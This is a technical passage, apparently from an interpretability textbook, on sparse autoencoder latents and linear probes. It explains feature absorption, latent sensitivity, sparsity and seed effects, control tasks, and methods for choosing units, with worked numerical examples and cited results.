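Both SAEs reconstruct all three tokens perfectly. The absorbing one reconstructs "short" as 0 × s + 1 × (s + t). If 9 per cent of tokens are other S words and 1 per cent are "short", the average penalty is 0.09 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.11 without absorption and 0.10 with it, so training favours absorption. This remains true if the decoder columns must have length one. The second latent then has to activate at 1.41 to make up for its shorter column, but the penalty for "short" is still lower than the 2 it would be without absorption.

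Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by training SAEs with four latents on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, more general feature, the latent for the general feature stopped activating on examples that contained both.

Absorption can also be partial. In an experiment where the general feature's strength varied slightly, its latent activated at 1.00 when the feature occurred alone, but at only 0.22 when the specific feature was also present. When the general feature's strength then fell from 1.00 to 0.75, its latent did not activate. Some absorption occurred even when the specific feature appeared without the general one 5 per cent of the time, lowering the general latent's activation from 1.00 to 0.67.

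To measure absorption in real SAEs, they counted the tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which all of the letter's own latents, including split ones, were silent. A token counted as absorbed if one other latent clearly had the largest ablation effect and pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is

absorption rate = absorbed tokens / tokens that the probe classifies correctly

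If the probe correctly classifies 1,000 S tokens and 50 of them count as absorbed, the rate is 5 per cent. Absorption occurred in every SAE the researchers tested, including hundreds of public ones, at higher rates in wider SAEs (those with more latents) and sparser ones. The true rates are probably higher, because the count leaves out cases in which several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent is weakly active. The method works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. In later layers, attention has already moved the information about the letter to the end of the prompt, so ablating latents at the word itself has little effect.

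### Latents that miss similar texts

Few concepts have labels as clear as first letters. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for misses without labels. They collected 15 short texts that activate a latent and had a language model write ten new texts with the property those texts share. The latent's sensitivity is the fraction of the new texts that activate it. Absorption is one cause of low sensitivity, but the test detects misses of any kind. Reading the texts that activate a latent cannot reveal its misses, because a miss is a text that should activate the latent but doesn't.

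They applied the test to an SAE with about one million latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Of the latents they tested, 1,347 scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability, in which a language model describes a latent and the score measures how well the description predicts where the latent activates. Most of these latents were also sensitive, but 82 of the 1,347 (6 per cent) activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 activated on at most a fifth.

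To check whether the new texts were poor imitations, people compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a latent with texts that did activate it, without knowing which was which. They rated 79 per cent of the failed texts as indistinguishable from the activating ones, compared with 83 per cent for genuine activating texts, so the failures were mostly due to the latents rather than the texts.

Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in SAEs with a million, where about one similar text in seven failed to activate the average latent. Sensitivity also fell with width in all seven SAE designs that Tian and colleagues compared. These averages cover the more common and simpler latents, because Tian and colleagues excluded latents that activated too rarely or needed more context than a short snippet provides. In the million-latent SAEs, they excluded 79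 per cent of latents.

### A latent for living rooms in English

A latent can also classify one kind of text almost perfectly and do poorly on another. In one task, Kantamneni and colleagues classified sentences by whether they contained the phrase "living room". Latent 122774, from an SAE with about 131,000 latents, had an automatically written description that mentioned living rooms. By itself, it reached an AUC of 0.99 on English test sentences, but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. A latent that never activated would have an AUC of 0.5, because every sentence would get the same score.

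They then had a language model translate the phrase into 15 languages. The latent was more active on the English phrase than on any of the translations, and it was not active at all on the French one. "Mentions of living rooms" therefore accurately described the texts that activated the latent, but was too broad a description of what it detects. Anthropic had reported many latents that do respond to the same concept in several languages, so researchers have to test each latent on the languages they care about.

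### When the sparsity level is wrong

Training an SAE requires choosing its L0, the number of latents active on a typical token. Researchers often treat this choice as a trade-off between a simpler description (lower L0) and a better reconstruction (higher L0). *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that the wrong L0 also changes what the latents mean.

SAEs with different values of L0 were trained on artificial activations made from 50 known features, with an average of 11 present in each activation. With an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered the features exactly. With an L0 of 18, it still learned many of them correctly but mixed others together. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features.

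An SAE that may use only five latents to represent 11 features cannot represent them all separately. It can reduce its average error by adding to each latent a little of the features that tend to occur with it and subtracting a little of those that tend not to. A latent for French poetry might then contain a small negative amount of "Harry Potter". At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the correct features had an error of 4.88. Choosing between them by reconstruction error at equal sparsity would therefore have selected the wrong SAE. In a smaller experiment, an SAE that started from the correct features moved away from them when trained with an L0 of 1.8 instead of the correct 2.

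Nobody knows the correct L0 for a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and tested k-sparse probes on more than 100 tasks. The probes did best on SAEs with an L0 of around 200, while many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. In the first-letter experiments of Chanin and colleagues, however, the cleanest latents came from SAEs with an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. At an L0 of 750, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that some latents had become cleaner while others had become more mixed, so no single value may suit every latent.

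### When another SAE finds different latents

An SAE starts training with random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) report in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds learn substantially different latents. Ghosh and colleagues themselves varied the amount of data, comparing each SAE trained on activations from 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with an SAE trained on 500 million.

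The latents of the two SAEs were paired to make the total cosine similarity as high as possible, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A latent has a consistent counterpart if both pairings give it the same partner, and a close match if both cosine similarities are also above 0.7. The table gives the results on Gemma-2-2B for ReLU SAEs, the standard design, and BatchTopK SAEs, which keep only the largest activations in each batch of tokens.

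| SAE design | Training tokens | Latents with a consistent counterpart | Latents with a close match |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |

A latent and its consistent counterpart from another training run can respond to different concepts. In one pair with an average similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the latent from the smaller training run responded to medical words, while its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with a similarity above 0.8, both latents responded to comparatives, such as those followed by "than".

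The SAEs trained on 25 or 50 million tokens reconstructed the activations almost as well as the one trained on 500 million, so good reconstruction does not show that another training run would find the same latents. More data made the latents more reproducible but did not consistently reduce absorption. Two SAEs trained on equal amounts of data would probably still have some mismatched latents, because changing the seed alone is enough to produce different ones.

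Groups of latents may be more stable than single ones. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who found that latents that change with the seed tend to lie in small subspaces that are stable across seeds. For example, one SAE might have latents along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another along (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each latent in the first SAE has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with its counterpart in the second, but both pairs span the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that these unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, so the instability may matter less than you might expect from the percentages.

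### Interpreting a silent latent

When a latent for French is inactive on a text, the text may still be in French and the model may still represent it as French. A more specific latent may have absorbed the French direction, or a second latent may cover that kind of French. Ablating the inactive latent would not reveal this, because its activation is already zero. A better check is to train a linear probe on the layer's full activation vector. If the probe detects French where the latent is inactive, the layer contains that information.

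The same problem affects safety monitoring. If a latent seems to detect harmful requests, its activation may be good evidence that a request is harmful, but a lack of activation is only weak evidence that a request is safe.

If a concept has split into two latents, a probe that uses both recovers it. Absorption is harder to repair, because each absorbed word can have its own latent. Suppose the main latent detects 850 of 1,000 different S words, and 150 separate latents have absorbed the rest. Adding one of these latents to the probe raises recall by only 0.1 percentage points, so a researcher who stops adding latents when the score levels off will stop at once. Chanin and colleagues therefore warn that describing a model's behaviour may take many more latents than researchers expect.

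A report on a single latent should therefore give its recall as well as its precision, measured on texts that the researcher collected without using the latent. These texts should include other languages and styles if the claim covers them. If the latent itself is the finding, the researcher should also train a second SAE with a different seed and check whether it contains a closely matching latent.

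## Probing a group of units

A linear probe on many units can detect a concept that no single unit detects well, because it adds up weak evidence and can subtract noise that the units share. But a high score does not always mean that the network represents the concept, since a probe with thousands of inputs may learn to solve the task another way.

### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose a neuron averages 1 on French text and 0 on other text, and its activation varies around these averages in a bell-shaped (normal) distribution with a standard deviation of 1. To find its AUC, pick one French text and one other text at random. The difference between their activations averages 1 and has a standard deviation of √2, because the two variances add up. The French text scores higher whenever this difference is positive, so

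AUC = Φ(1/√2) = Φ(0.71) = 0.76

Here Φ(x) is the chance that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x.

When a probe adds up n such neurons, the gap between the class averages grows to n. If the neurons' noise is independent, the standard deviation grows only to √n, so the gap is √n standard deviations wide and the AUC is Φ(√n/√2). With 25 neurons, the gap is 5 standard deviations and the AUC is 0.9998.

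Real neurons share some of their noise. A long or unusual text may raise many of them at once, for example. If the noise of every pair of neurons has a correlation of ρ, then

gap in standard deviations = n / √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

With 25 neurons and ρ = 0.1, this is 25 / √85 = 2.71, for an AUC of 0.97.

| Neurons | AUC, independent noise | AUC, noise correlated at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
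| 4 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 25 | 0.9998 | 0.97 |
| 100 | above 0.9999 | 0.98 |

As n grows, the gap approaches 1/√ρ, which is 3.16 here. The AUC therefore never exceeds 0.987, however many neurons the probe uses.

### A useless neuron that completes a perfect probe

Shared noise can also help. Suppose neuron A's activation is s + r and neuron B's is r, where s is 1 for French text and 0 for other text, and r is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A alone has an AUC of 0.76, and B alone has 0.5 because its activation doesn't depend on whether the text is French. But A − B = s, which separates the classes perfectly.

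For example, a French text with r = −0.4 gives A = 0.6 and B = −0.4, and an English text with r = 0.9 gives A = 0.9 and B = 0.9. Neuron A has a higher value for the English text, but A − B is 1 for the French text and 0 for the English one.

Anyone who examined the units one at a time would discard B, since it behaves the same way on both classes. A probe trained on both units gives B a weight as large as A's, with the opposite sign. So a unit with a large weight is useful in combination with the others but may carry no information about the concept on its own.

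### Three neurons for "social security"

Gurnee and colleagues found a group of this kind in a real language model. Three neurons in the same layer of a Pythia model activate on "social security" and mostly stay inactive on phrases that contain only one of the two words. All three are polysemantic, and some unrelated phrases activate them more strongly than "social security" does. Yet the sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens the researchers observed.

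The sum works because the three neurons have little in common apart from this phrase. The following activations are invented, but show the principle:

| Phrase | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "social security" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| "prime factors" | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| "public health" | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| "high school" | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Each neuron has a stronger response to some other phrase, but a cut-off of 2.5 on the sum picks out "social security".

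Two-word phrases suit this arrangement because only one of them can end at a given token. A neuron can also detect a phrase sharply by combining the current token with the previous one. Gurnee and colleagues expect a concept such as "is in French" to be harder to store this way, because the model may have to gather many small pieces of evidence and the boundary between French and non-French text is less clear.

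### Sparse probes and the curve over k

Training k-sparse probes, which use at most k units, for several values of k shows how many units it takes to recover a concept. To draw the curve:

1. For k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, choose k units using the training set (there are several methods, covered in the next section) and train a logistic regression on them.
2. Use the validation set to set the penalty on large weights and, if there are several candidate layers, to pick the layer.
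3. Plot the test AUC against k, with each doubling of k taking up the same width.
4. Add the score of a probe on all units, and the scores of probes on k randomly chosen units.

The random units matter because almost any large set of units may do fairly well. In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) trained probes on all 9,984 neurons of BERT, ranked the neurons by the probe's weights, and then set all but a fifth of them to zero. On part-of-speech tagging (labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on), the probe was right 90 per cent of the time with the top fifth of the neurons and 28 per cent with a random fifth. On a more detailed syntactic labelling task, it was right 75 per cent of the time with the top fifth and 71 per cent with a random fifth. Without the random result, a reader might conclude from the 75 per cent that the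 researchers had found the neurons for syntax.

In recent results, adding neurons to a probe sometimes raises its score quickly and sometimes slowly. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, trained sparse probes on the MLP neurons of Gemma 3 4B. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the average AUC in the first layer rose from 0.891 with one neuron to 0.991 with eight. For the 113 classification tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues, which cover subjects such as sentiment, code and factual recall, the average rose only from 0.877 with one neuron to 0.899 with four and 0.919 with sixteen. The last three scores are probably a little too high, because the researchers picked the best layer for each task by its test AUC.

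If the other 15 neurons had been as good as the first, with independent noise, the AUC would have risen from 0.877 to above 0.9999. The actual rise was slow, which means that each added neuron is weaker than the first or largely repeats what the probe already has. It can also mean that the labels are noisy or that the layer lacks part of the information. The probe on all units helps to tell these cases apart. If it scores much higher than the sparse probes, the missing information is in the layer but spread over many units.

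If a probe's performance rises steeply and levels off at k = 8, the network may still use more than eight neurons for the concept, because a sparse probe leaves out neurons that repeat information it already has. For the compound words, Gurnee and colleagues found between one and five neurons that stood out, but each of the 50 best neurons had a high F1 score on its own. A researcher can find the omitted neurons by removing the chosen ones from the data and training the probe again.

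A high score at k = 1 also does not show that a neuron is dedicated to the concept. For each two-word phrase, Shabalin and Piotrowski took the best single neuron in the first six layers and looked up the text that activated it most strongly in a large collection. In Gemma 3 4B, that text contained the phrase in 0.0 per cent of the 1,500 cases. The neurons could still score well because the negative examples always contained one of the two words without the other. A neuron can separate "social security" from these examples if it responds more strongly to it than to phrases such as "national security", even if it responds more strongly still to other text.

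The same check gave 75.6 per cent for the latents of a transcoder. A transcoder is related to a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. The highest figure for neurons was 20.1 per cent, in Gemma 4 26B, a larger model that has many more neurons per layer and uses only some of them for each token. Both latents and neurons can produce a high AUC, so the AUC alone cannot show whether either has a unit for the phrase.

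### What a rising curve can mean

If a probe does badly with one unit and well with several, the concept may be in superposition. Gurnee and colleagues warn that it may instead be a union of narrower concepts or a combination of broader ones.

A network could have ten neurons that each detect athletes from one of ten equally common sports and nothing else. A probe for "is an athlete" that uses one of these neurons ranks a tenth of the athletes above non-athletes and ties the rest with them, for an AUC of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. With five neurons the AUC is 0.75, and with all ten it is 1. The AUC rises steadily as neurons are added, even though each neuron has a single clear meaning.

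A network might represent "is a living female soccer player" with a combination of three neurons, one for living people, one for women and one for soccer players. If half of the people in a dataset have each property, independently of the others, the AUC for the full concept is 0.79 with one neuron, 0.93 with two and 1 with all three. Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive.

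To tell a union apart from superposition, record which of the chosen units are active on each positive example. With a union, usually only one unit is active at a time, such as the basketball neuron for a basketball player. With superposition, as in the "social security" case, several are active together. That is also true of a combination, so this test cannot separate a combination from superposition. It helps to look at what else activates each unit:

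| How the network stores the concept | Units active on a positive example | Other inputs that activate each unit |
|---|---|---|
| union | usually one | few or none |
| combination | all | one broader concept, such as all living people |
| superposition | several | many unrelated concepts |

The last column depends on judgement, because people disagree about which concepts are related. Several polysemantic neurons can also be active together without superposition if concepts lie along directions that do not line up with the neurons. To check whether the neurons are meaningful axes, Gurnee and colleagues compared the 50 best single neurons for each compound word with the 50 best coordinates after multiplying the activations by a random matrix. The neurons predicted the compound words better. They supported the claim that the model has more concepts than neurons with a general argument that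 internet text contains far more phrases, names and facts than the model has neurons.

Unions also complicate comparisons between models. A small model may have one neuron for text in capital letters, whereas a larger one may have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting in online posts. The larger model would need more neurons to match the smaller model's score, even though each of its neurons is more specific. Gurnee and colleagues probed seven Pythia models with k ranging from 256 down to 1. Larger models needed fewer neurons for programming languages and facts about people, but the number changed little for parts of speech and compound words.

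### When the probe learns the task itself

The main objection to probing a group of units is that the probe may learn the task itself instead of decoding an answer the network has already computed. Evaluating the probe on a test set can reveal whether it has only fitted chance patterns in its training examples.

However, a test set does not reveal whether a probe has memorised words. If "dog" is a noun throughout the training set, the probe can learn to label that word a noun, and this approach will also work on most of the test set. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) compared probes with a rule that gives each word its most frequent tag. The rule tagged 91.6 per cent of English words correctly, while a probe on a translation model's activations tagged 93.5 per cent correctly. Most of the probe's accuracy could therefore have come from recognising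 individual words.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. A control task keeps the inputs and the set of possible labels but gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. "Dog" might always count as an adverb. The network has no reason to represent these labels, so the probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their labels. The selectivity of a probe is then

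selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

This has nothing to do with the selectivity index of a unit, which compares the unit's average activations on different classes.

Hewitt and Liang tested probes for 45 part-of-speech tags on ELMo, a 2018 language model. They compared linear probes with small neural networks with a hidden layer. They also limited some linear probes by making them first compress the activation vector to ten numbers.

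| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| linear, compressed to ten numbers | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the probe with the large hidden layer can memorise arbitrary labels nearly as well as it can learn the real ones. Smaller training sets and penalties on large weights also made probes more selective on some tasks. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably make probes more selective.

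Selectivity can also change conclusions about the network. The linear probe's selectivity was 31.4 on ELMo's second layer, 26.0 on its first and 20.6 on a network with an untrained upper part. Its accuracy was 96.6, 97.2 and 96.3 per cent respectively, so by accuracy alone the second layer seems to add almost nothing. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe on the second has to rely more on what the network has learned about parts of speech.

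### Choosing a control task

Control tasks are still in use. Barez and colleagues present them as a baseline for probes, and note that when selectivity is low, nobody can tell whether the probe has relied on spurious features. The random labels must follow a pattern that the probe could learn. If each example were labelled at random, all probes would score at chance on new examples, and the control could not detect memorised words.

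Position can also be such a pattern. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will work when copied into another run of the model. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detect something besides position.

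For "is in French", the pattern might be the website that supplied each text. A researcher could give each site a random label and test how well a probe learns those labels. Shuffling the real labels within sites would work only if some sites supplied both French and other texts. If none did, the researcher cannot tell from the probe's score whether it is detecting language or source, and needs different data.

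*Excess Separability* (2026) uses probes to detect whether a model has seen benchmark questions in training. It pairs a random-label task with the best classifier that the researchers can build from surface differences between the two sets of texts. For a probe that detects French, such a classifier could count accented letters. A probe that does no better than this classifier gives no evidence that the network represents anything more abstract.

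### What control tasks miss

Control tasks assume that accuracy on random labels reflects the probe alone. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this by replacing all of GPT-2's weights with random ones. They compared two probes, one linear and one with a hidden layer, with a short prefix trained to make the model itself output the tag.

| Method | Tags, trained model | Control, trained model | Tags, random model | Control, random model |
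|---|---|---|---|---|
| prefix | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| hidden layer | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| linear | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |

Every method did much worse on the control task when the network's weights were random. So control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe, presumably because words are easier to tell apart in a trained network.

The two checks also give conflicting results for the prefix. It has the lowest selectivity on the trained model (19.8, compared with 40.8 for the linear probe), which suggests that it learns the most by itself. But on the random model, which has learned nothing, it hardly beats always choosing the most common tag (12.6 per cent accuracy), while the linear probe reaches 38.8 per cent, so the prefix seems to learn the least by itself. A researcher should therefore run both checks and use selectivity to compare probes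 on the same activations, not as a measure of how much the network has learned.

### How simple a probe should be

One response is to use the simplest probe that works. A simple probe has less room to memorise, and linear probes were the most selective ones that Hewitt and Liang tested. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) also recount an argument for simple probes from information theory in *Pareto Probing*. Under a weak assumption, a network's activations contain as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself. A powerful enough probe could then recover any property that can be worked out from the sentence, and its success would reveal nothing about the network.

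Training does not generally push networks to make every property linearly readable. When Hewitt and Liang trained probes to find the word each word depends on grammatically, the most accurate probe had two hidden layers, even when they chose the settings for selectivity. If a linear probe fails, that shows only that the property is not linearly readable at that point in the network.

Pimentel and colleagues also show that simplicity alone is a poor standard for choosing a probe. Suppose you replace the activations with a list that has one entry for each word in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the current word and 0 for the rest. The simplest probes predict parts of speech better from this list than from BERT's activations, because word identity is the most useful single fact for the task and the list provides it directly. This does not mean that the list contains more grammatical information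 than the activations. Pimentel and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against probe complexity and comparing the whole curves. They also suggest harder tasks, such as working out the full grammatical structure of a sentence, for which word identity is not enough.

The curve over k is a plot of this kind, with the number of units as the measure of complexity. A k-sparse probe has only k weights and an offset, so it can memorise little. But choosing k units out of thousands adds flexibility that the number of weights does not reflect, so the units for a control probe should be chosen separately, using the control labels.

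### Concentrated and spread-out information

Before researchers probed today's language models, they studied how many neurons it takes to recover a linguistic property. Dalvi and colleagues ranked neurons in translation models and small language models by the size of their weights in a probe, and found that closed classes, such as determiners and conjunctions, involved fewer neurons than open ones, such as verbs and locations. A closed class has few members, so a few neurons that detect specific words can cover it. Verbs may need more neurons because they include many kinds of word.

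Durrani and colleagues applied a similar ranking to four models, including T-ELMo, a transformer-based version of ELMo. They kept adding neurons until a retrained probe scored within about half a percentage point of the probe trained on all neurons.

| Task | BERT | XLNet | T-ELMo | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| parts of speech | 4% | 4% | 6% | 12% |
| word meaning categories | 4% | 4% | 10% | 10% |
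| dividing sentences into phrases | 10% | 10% | 12% | 32% |
| detailed syntactic labels | 15% | 15% | 33% | 33% |

Syntax needed more neurons than parts of speech in every model. Because the models differ in size, the differences between them are smaller than they look; for parts of speech, all four needed between 368 and 430 neurons. Using fewer neurons also made the probes more selective. On BERT, selectivity for parts of speech rose from 14 with all 9,984 neurons to 32 with the best 400. A better ranking might have found smaller sets, and the neurons left out may carry much of the same information, so these figures show how many neurons were enough for a probe, not where the network encodes grammar.

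How concentrated a concept looks also depends on which units are probed. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) compares probes for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in two Gemma 2 models. The probe on the coordinates of the residual stream had weights that were all close to zero. The probe on the latents of a sparse autoencoder had a few large weights and the rest near zero, but it was less accurate.

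The small weights do not show that the model represents sycophancy through many weak signals, because a probe that had found a single direction could have equally small weights. The residual stream of Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 coordinates, so a unit-length direction spread evenly across them has an entry of only 1/√2304 ≈ 0.02 on each.

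## Choosing which units enter the probe

A sparse autoencoder may have from 16,000 to a million latents, while a labelled dataset often has only a few hundred examples. A probe with more weights than examples can easily fit chance patterns in its training data, so most researchers first choose a small number of latents and train the probe only on those.

Researchers cannot try every combination of units. A dictionary of 16,384 latents contains 134 million pairs and about ten billion billion sets of five. All practical methods therefore take shortcuts, and most use the class labels to choose units.

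### Mean difference

Mean-difference selection gives each unit j the score

s_j = |average of z_j over positive examples − average of z_j over negative examples|

and keeps the k units with the highest scores. It takes one pass through the training data and no training. Because of the absolute value, it also keeps units that are *less* active on French than on other text.

The invented example below has four latents and eight short texts. Each number is a latent's total activation on one text. The standard deviation is the one within the two classes.

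| Latent | French texts | Other texts | Mean difference | Mean difference / standard deviation | AUC alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: formal prose | 14, 6, 8, 12 | 9, 5, 11, 3 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 2: French function words | 2, 3, 0, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 2.31 | 0.88 |
| 3: French articles | 1, 2, 0, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.5 | 1.90 | 0.88 |
| 4: French place names | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.63 |

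With k = 2, mean-difference selection keeps latents 1 and 2. Latent 1 ranks first only because its activations are large. It varies so much within each class that a probe on both latents does no better than a probe on latent 2 alone.

Dividing by the standard deviation fixes this, and latents 2 and 3 come first. But they are near-duplicates, and neither activates on the third French text, which is a list of places, so the AUC is still 0.88. Latent 4 comes last on both measures, but it activates on exactly that text, and a probe on latents 2 and 4 separates the classes perfectly.

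Any method that scores units one at a time keeps duplicates and drops units that are useful only in combination with others, such as a neuron that cancels another neuron's noise.

### Probe weights and mutual information

Another approach is to train a probe on all the units and keep those with the largest absolute weights. The training loss includes an L1 penalty, λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …), which drives many weights to exactly zero. Because training adjusts all the weights together, this method can keep latent 4 and drop either latent 2 or latent 3.

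Chance details of the training data may determine which of two near-duplicate latents keeps a nonzero weight, so a weight of zero does not show that a latent is unrelated to the concept. The weights also depend on the scale of the activations. If a latent's activations were ten times larger, a tenth of the weight would have the same effect, so researchers should rescale the units before comparing weights.

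Kantamneni and colleagues combined the two methods. They chose 16 or 128 latents by mean difference on the training data, then trained a probe with an L1 penalty on those latents.

Mutual information measures how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class:

I = Σ p(z, y) log₂ [p(z, y) / (p(z) p(y))]

Suppose you record only whether a latent is active. With four French texts and four others, the uncertainty about the class is 1 bit. Latent 2 is active on three texts, all French, so no uncertainty remains for those. It is silent on the other five, one of which is French, so 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain for each of those. The mutual information between the latent's activity and the class is therefore 1 − (5/8) × 0.72 = 0.55 bits. For latent 4, it is 0.14 bits.

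Mutual information can detect relationships that comparing averages misses. For instance, a unit might have medium activations on French text and either low or high activations on other text. But a linear probe on that unit alone could not make much use of this. Mutual information is also slow to estimate for continuous activations. Like comparing averages, it scores units one at a time, so it can select duplicates and miss units that are informative only in combination.

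### Searching for a set of units

Greedy forward selection starts with the best single unit and repeatedly adds the unit that most improves the group's score. In the example, it would choose latent 2 and then latent 4, because adding latent 3 to latent 2 doesn't improve the score.

Choosing 16 of 16,384 latents this way takes a lot of compute, because it means training about 262,000 small probes. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2020) avoided this in networks with fewer units by fitting a multivariate normal distribution to each class once. They could then work out the classifier for any subset of units without further training.

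Greedy selection can still miss the best set, because the best single unit may not belong to the best pair. Neurons A and B from the shared-noise example separate the classes perfectly together, but the better one alone has an AUC of only 0.76. If a neuron C has an AUC of 0.8, greedy selection starts with C and cannot find that pair.

Iterative pruning trains a probe on many units, keeps those with the largest weights, retrains on those, and repeats until k units remain. Gurnee and colleagues, who call this adaptive thresholding, recommend it for studying many values of k because a single run produces a probe for each size along the way. A unit dropped early cannot return, even if it would have been useful in a smaller set. The probe also has the most weights in the early rounds, when it can most easily fit chance patterns in the data.

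For small k, some algorithms can prove they have found the best possible subset. Gurnee and colleagues used one that repeatedly rules out groups of subsets that cannot be optimal. To make it fast enough, they first cut each layer to the 50 neurons with the largest mean differences and stopped the search after a minute, which was often too short for the larger values of k. The guarantee covers only the training loss, for those 50 neurons and one setting of the penalty on large weights, so a different subset could still score better on new texts.

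### How much the method matters

Gurnee and colleagues compared all of these methods except greedy selection and pruning on more than 100 features in seven Pythia models. They trained the same kind of logistic regression on the neurons each method selected. The table gives the average F1 score on new data, using the best layer for each feature and model.

| Method | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 8 | Time in seconds |
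|---|---|---|---|---|
| random neurons | 0.573 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| mean difference | 0.832 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| weights with an L1 penalty | 0.818 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| mutual information | 0.831 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| optimal subsets | 0.831 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

With two classes, the F-statistic ranks units in the same order as the mean difference divided by the standard deviation, so scaling made no visible difference here. Methods that consider units together did slightly worse or no better at k = 1 but gained up to 1.6 percentage points at k = 8, as you would expect if selecting by mean difference starts to add duplicate units.

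The table probably understates the differences between methods. The researchers first cut each layer to the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean differences, which may have removed neurons that are useful only in combination. The random neurons probably came from the same 1,024, in which case labels influenced that row too. The table also covers only neurons, so it doesn't show whether scaling matters as little for SAE latents, many of which are inactive on most texts.

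### The sparse probing test in SAEBench

SAEBench is a widely used set of tests for comparing sparse autoencoders. Its sparse probing test measures how well a few latents can identify a concept. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, describe the procedure:

1. Take 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, covering professions in biographies, product reviews, languages, programming languages and news topics. Each task has 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples.
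2. Cut each text to 128 tokens, run it through the model and the SAE, and average each latent's activation over the tokens.
3. Choose the k latents with the largest mean difference, for k = 1, 2 and 5.
4. Train a logistic regression on those latents and report its accuracy on the test examples.

Karvonen and colleagues chose the mean difference because it is fast and had done about as well as more complex methods in Gurnee and colleagues' comparison. They focus on k = 1 because a concept is easiest to interpret when it corresponds to a single latent.

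Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the test on one SAE with five random seeds. At k = 1, the average accuracy was 0.722, and the scores of two SAEs would have to differ by at least 0.035 for a single run of each to show reliably which is better. At k = 5, the accuracy was 0.852 and the required difference was 0.012. A newer version of the test uses the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues and sets the strength of an L1 penalty by cross-validation. Its required differences are smaller, at 0.004 for k = 1 and 0.008 for k = 5.

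Changing k can also change which SAE looks best. When Chanin compared four variants of the same SAE design, the original test's rankings at k = 1 and k = 10 had a correlation of −0.4.

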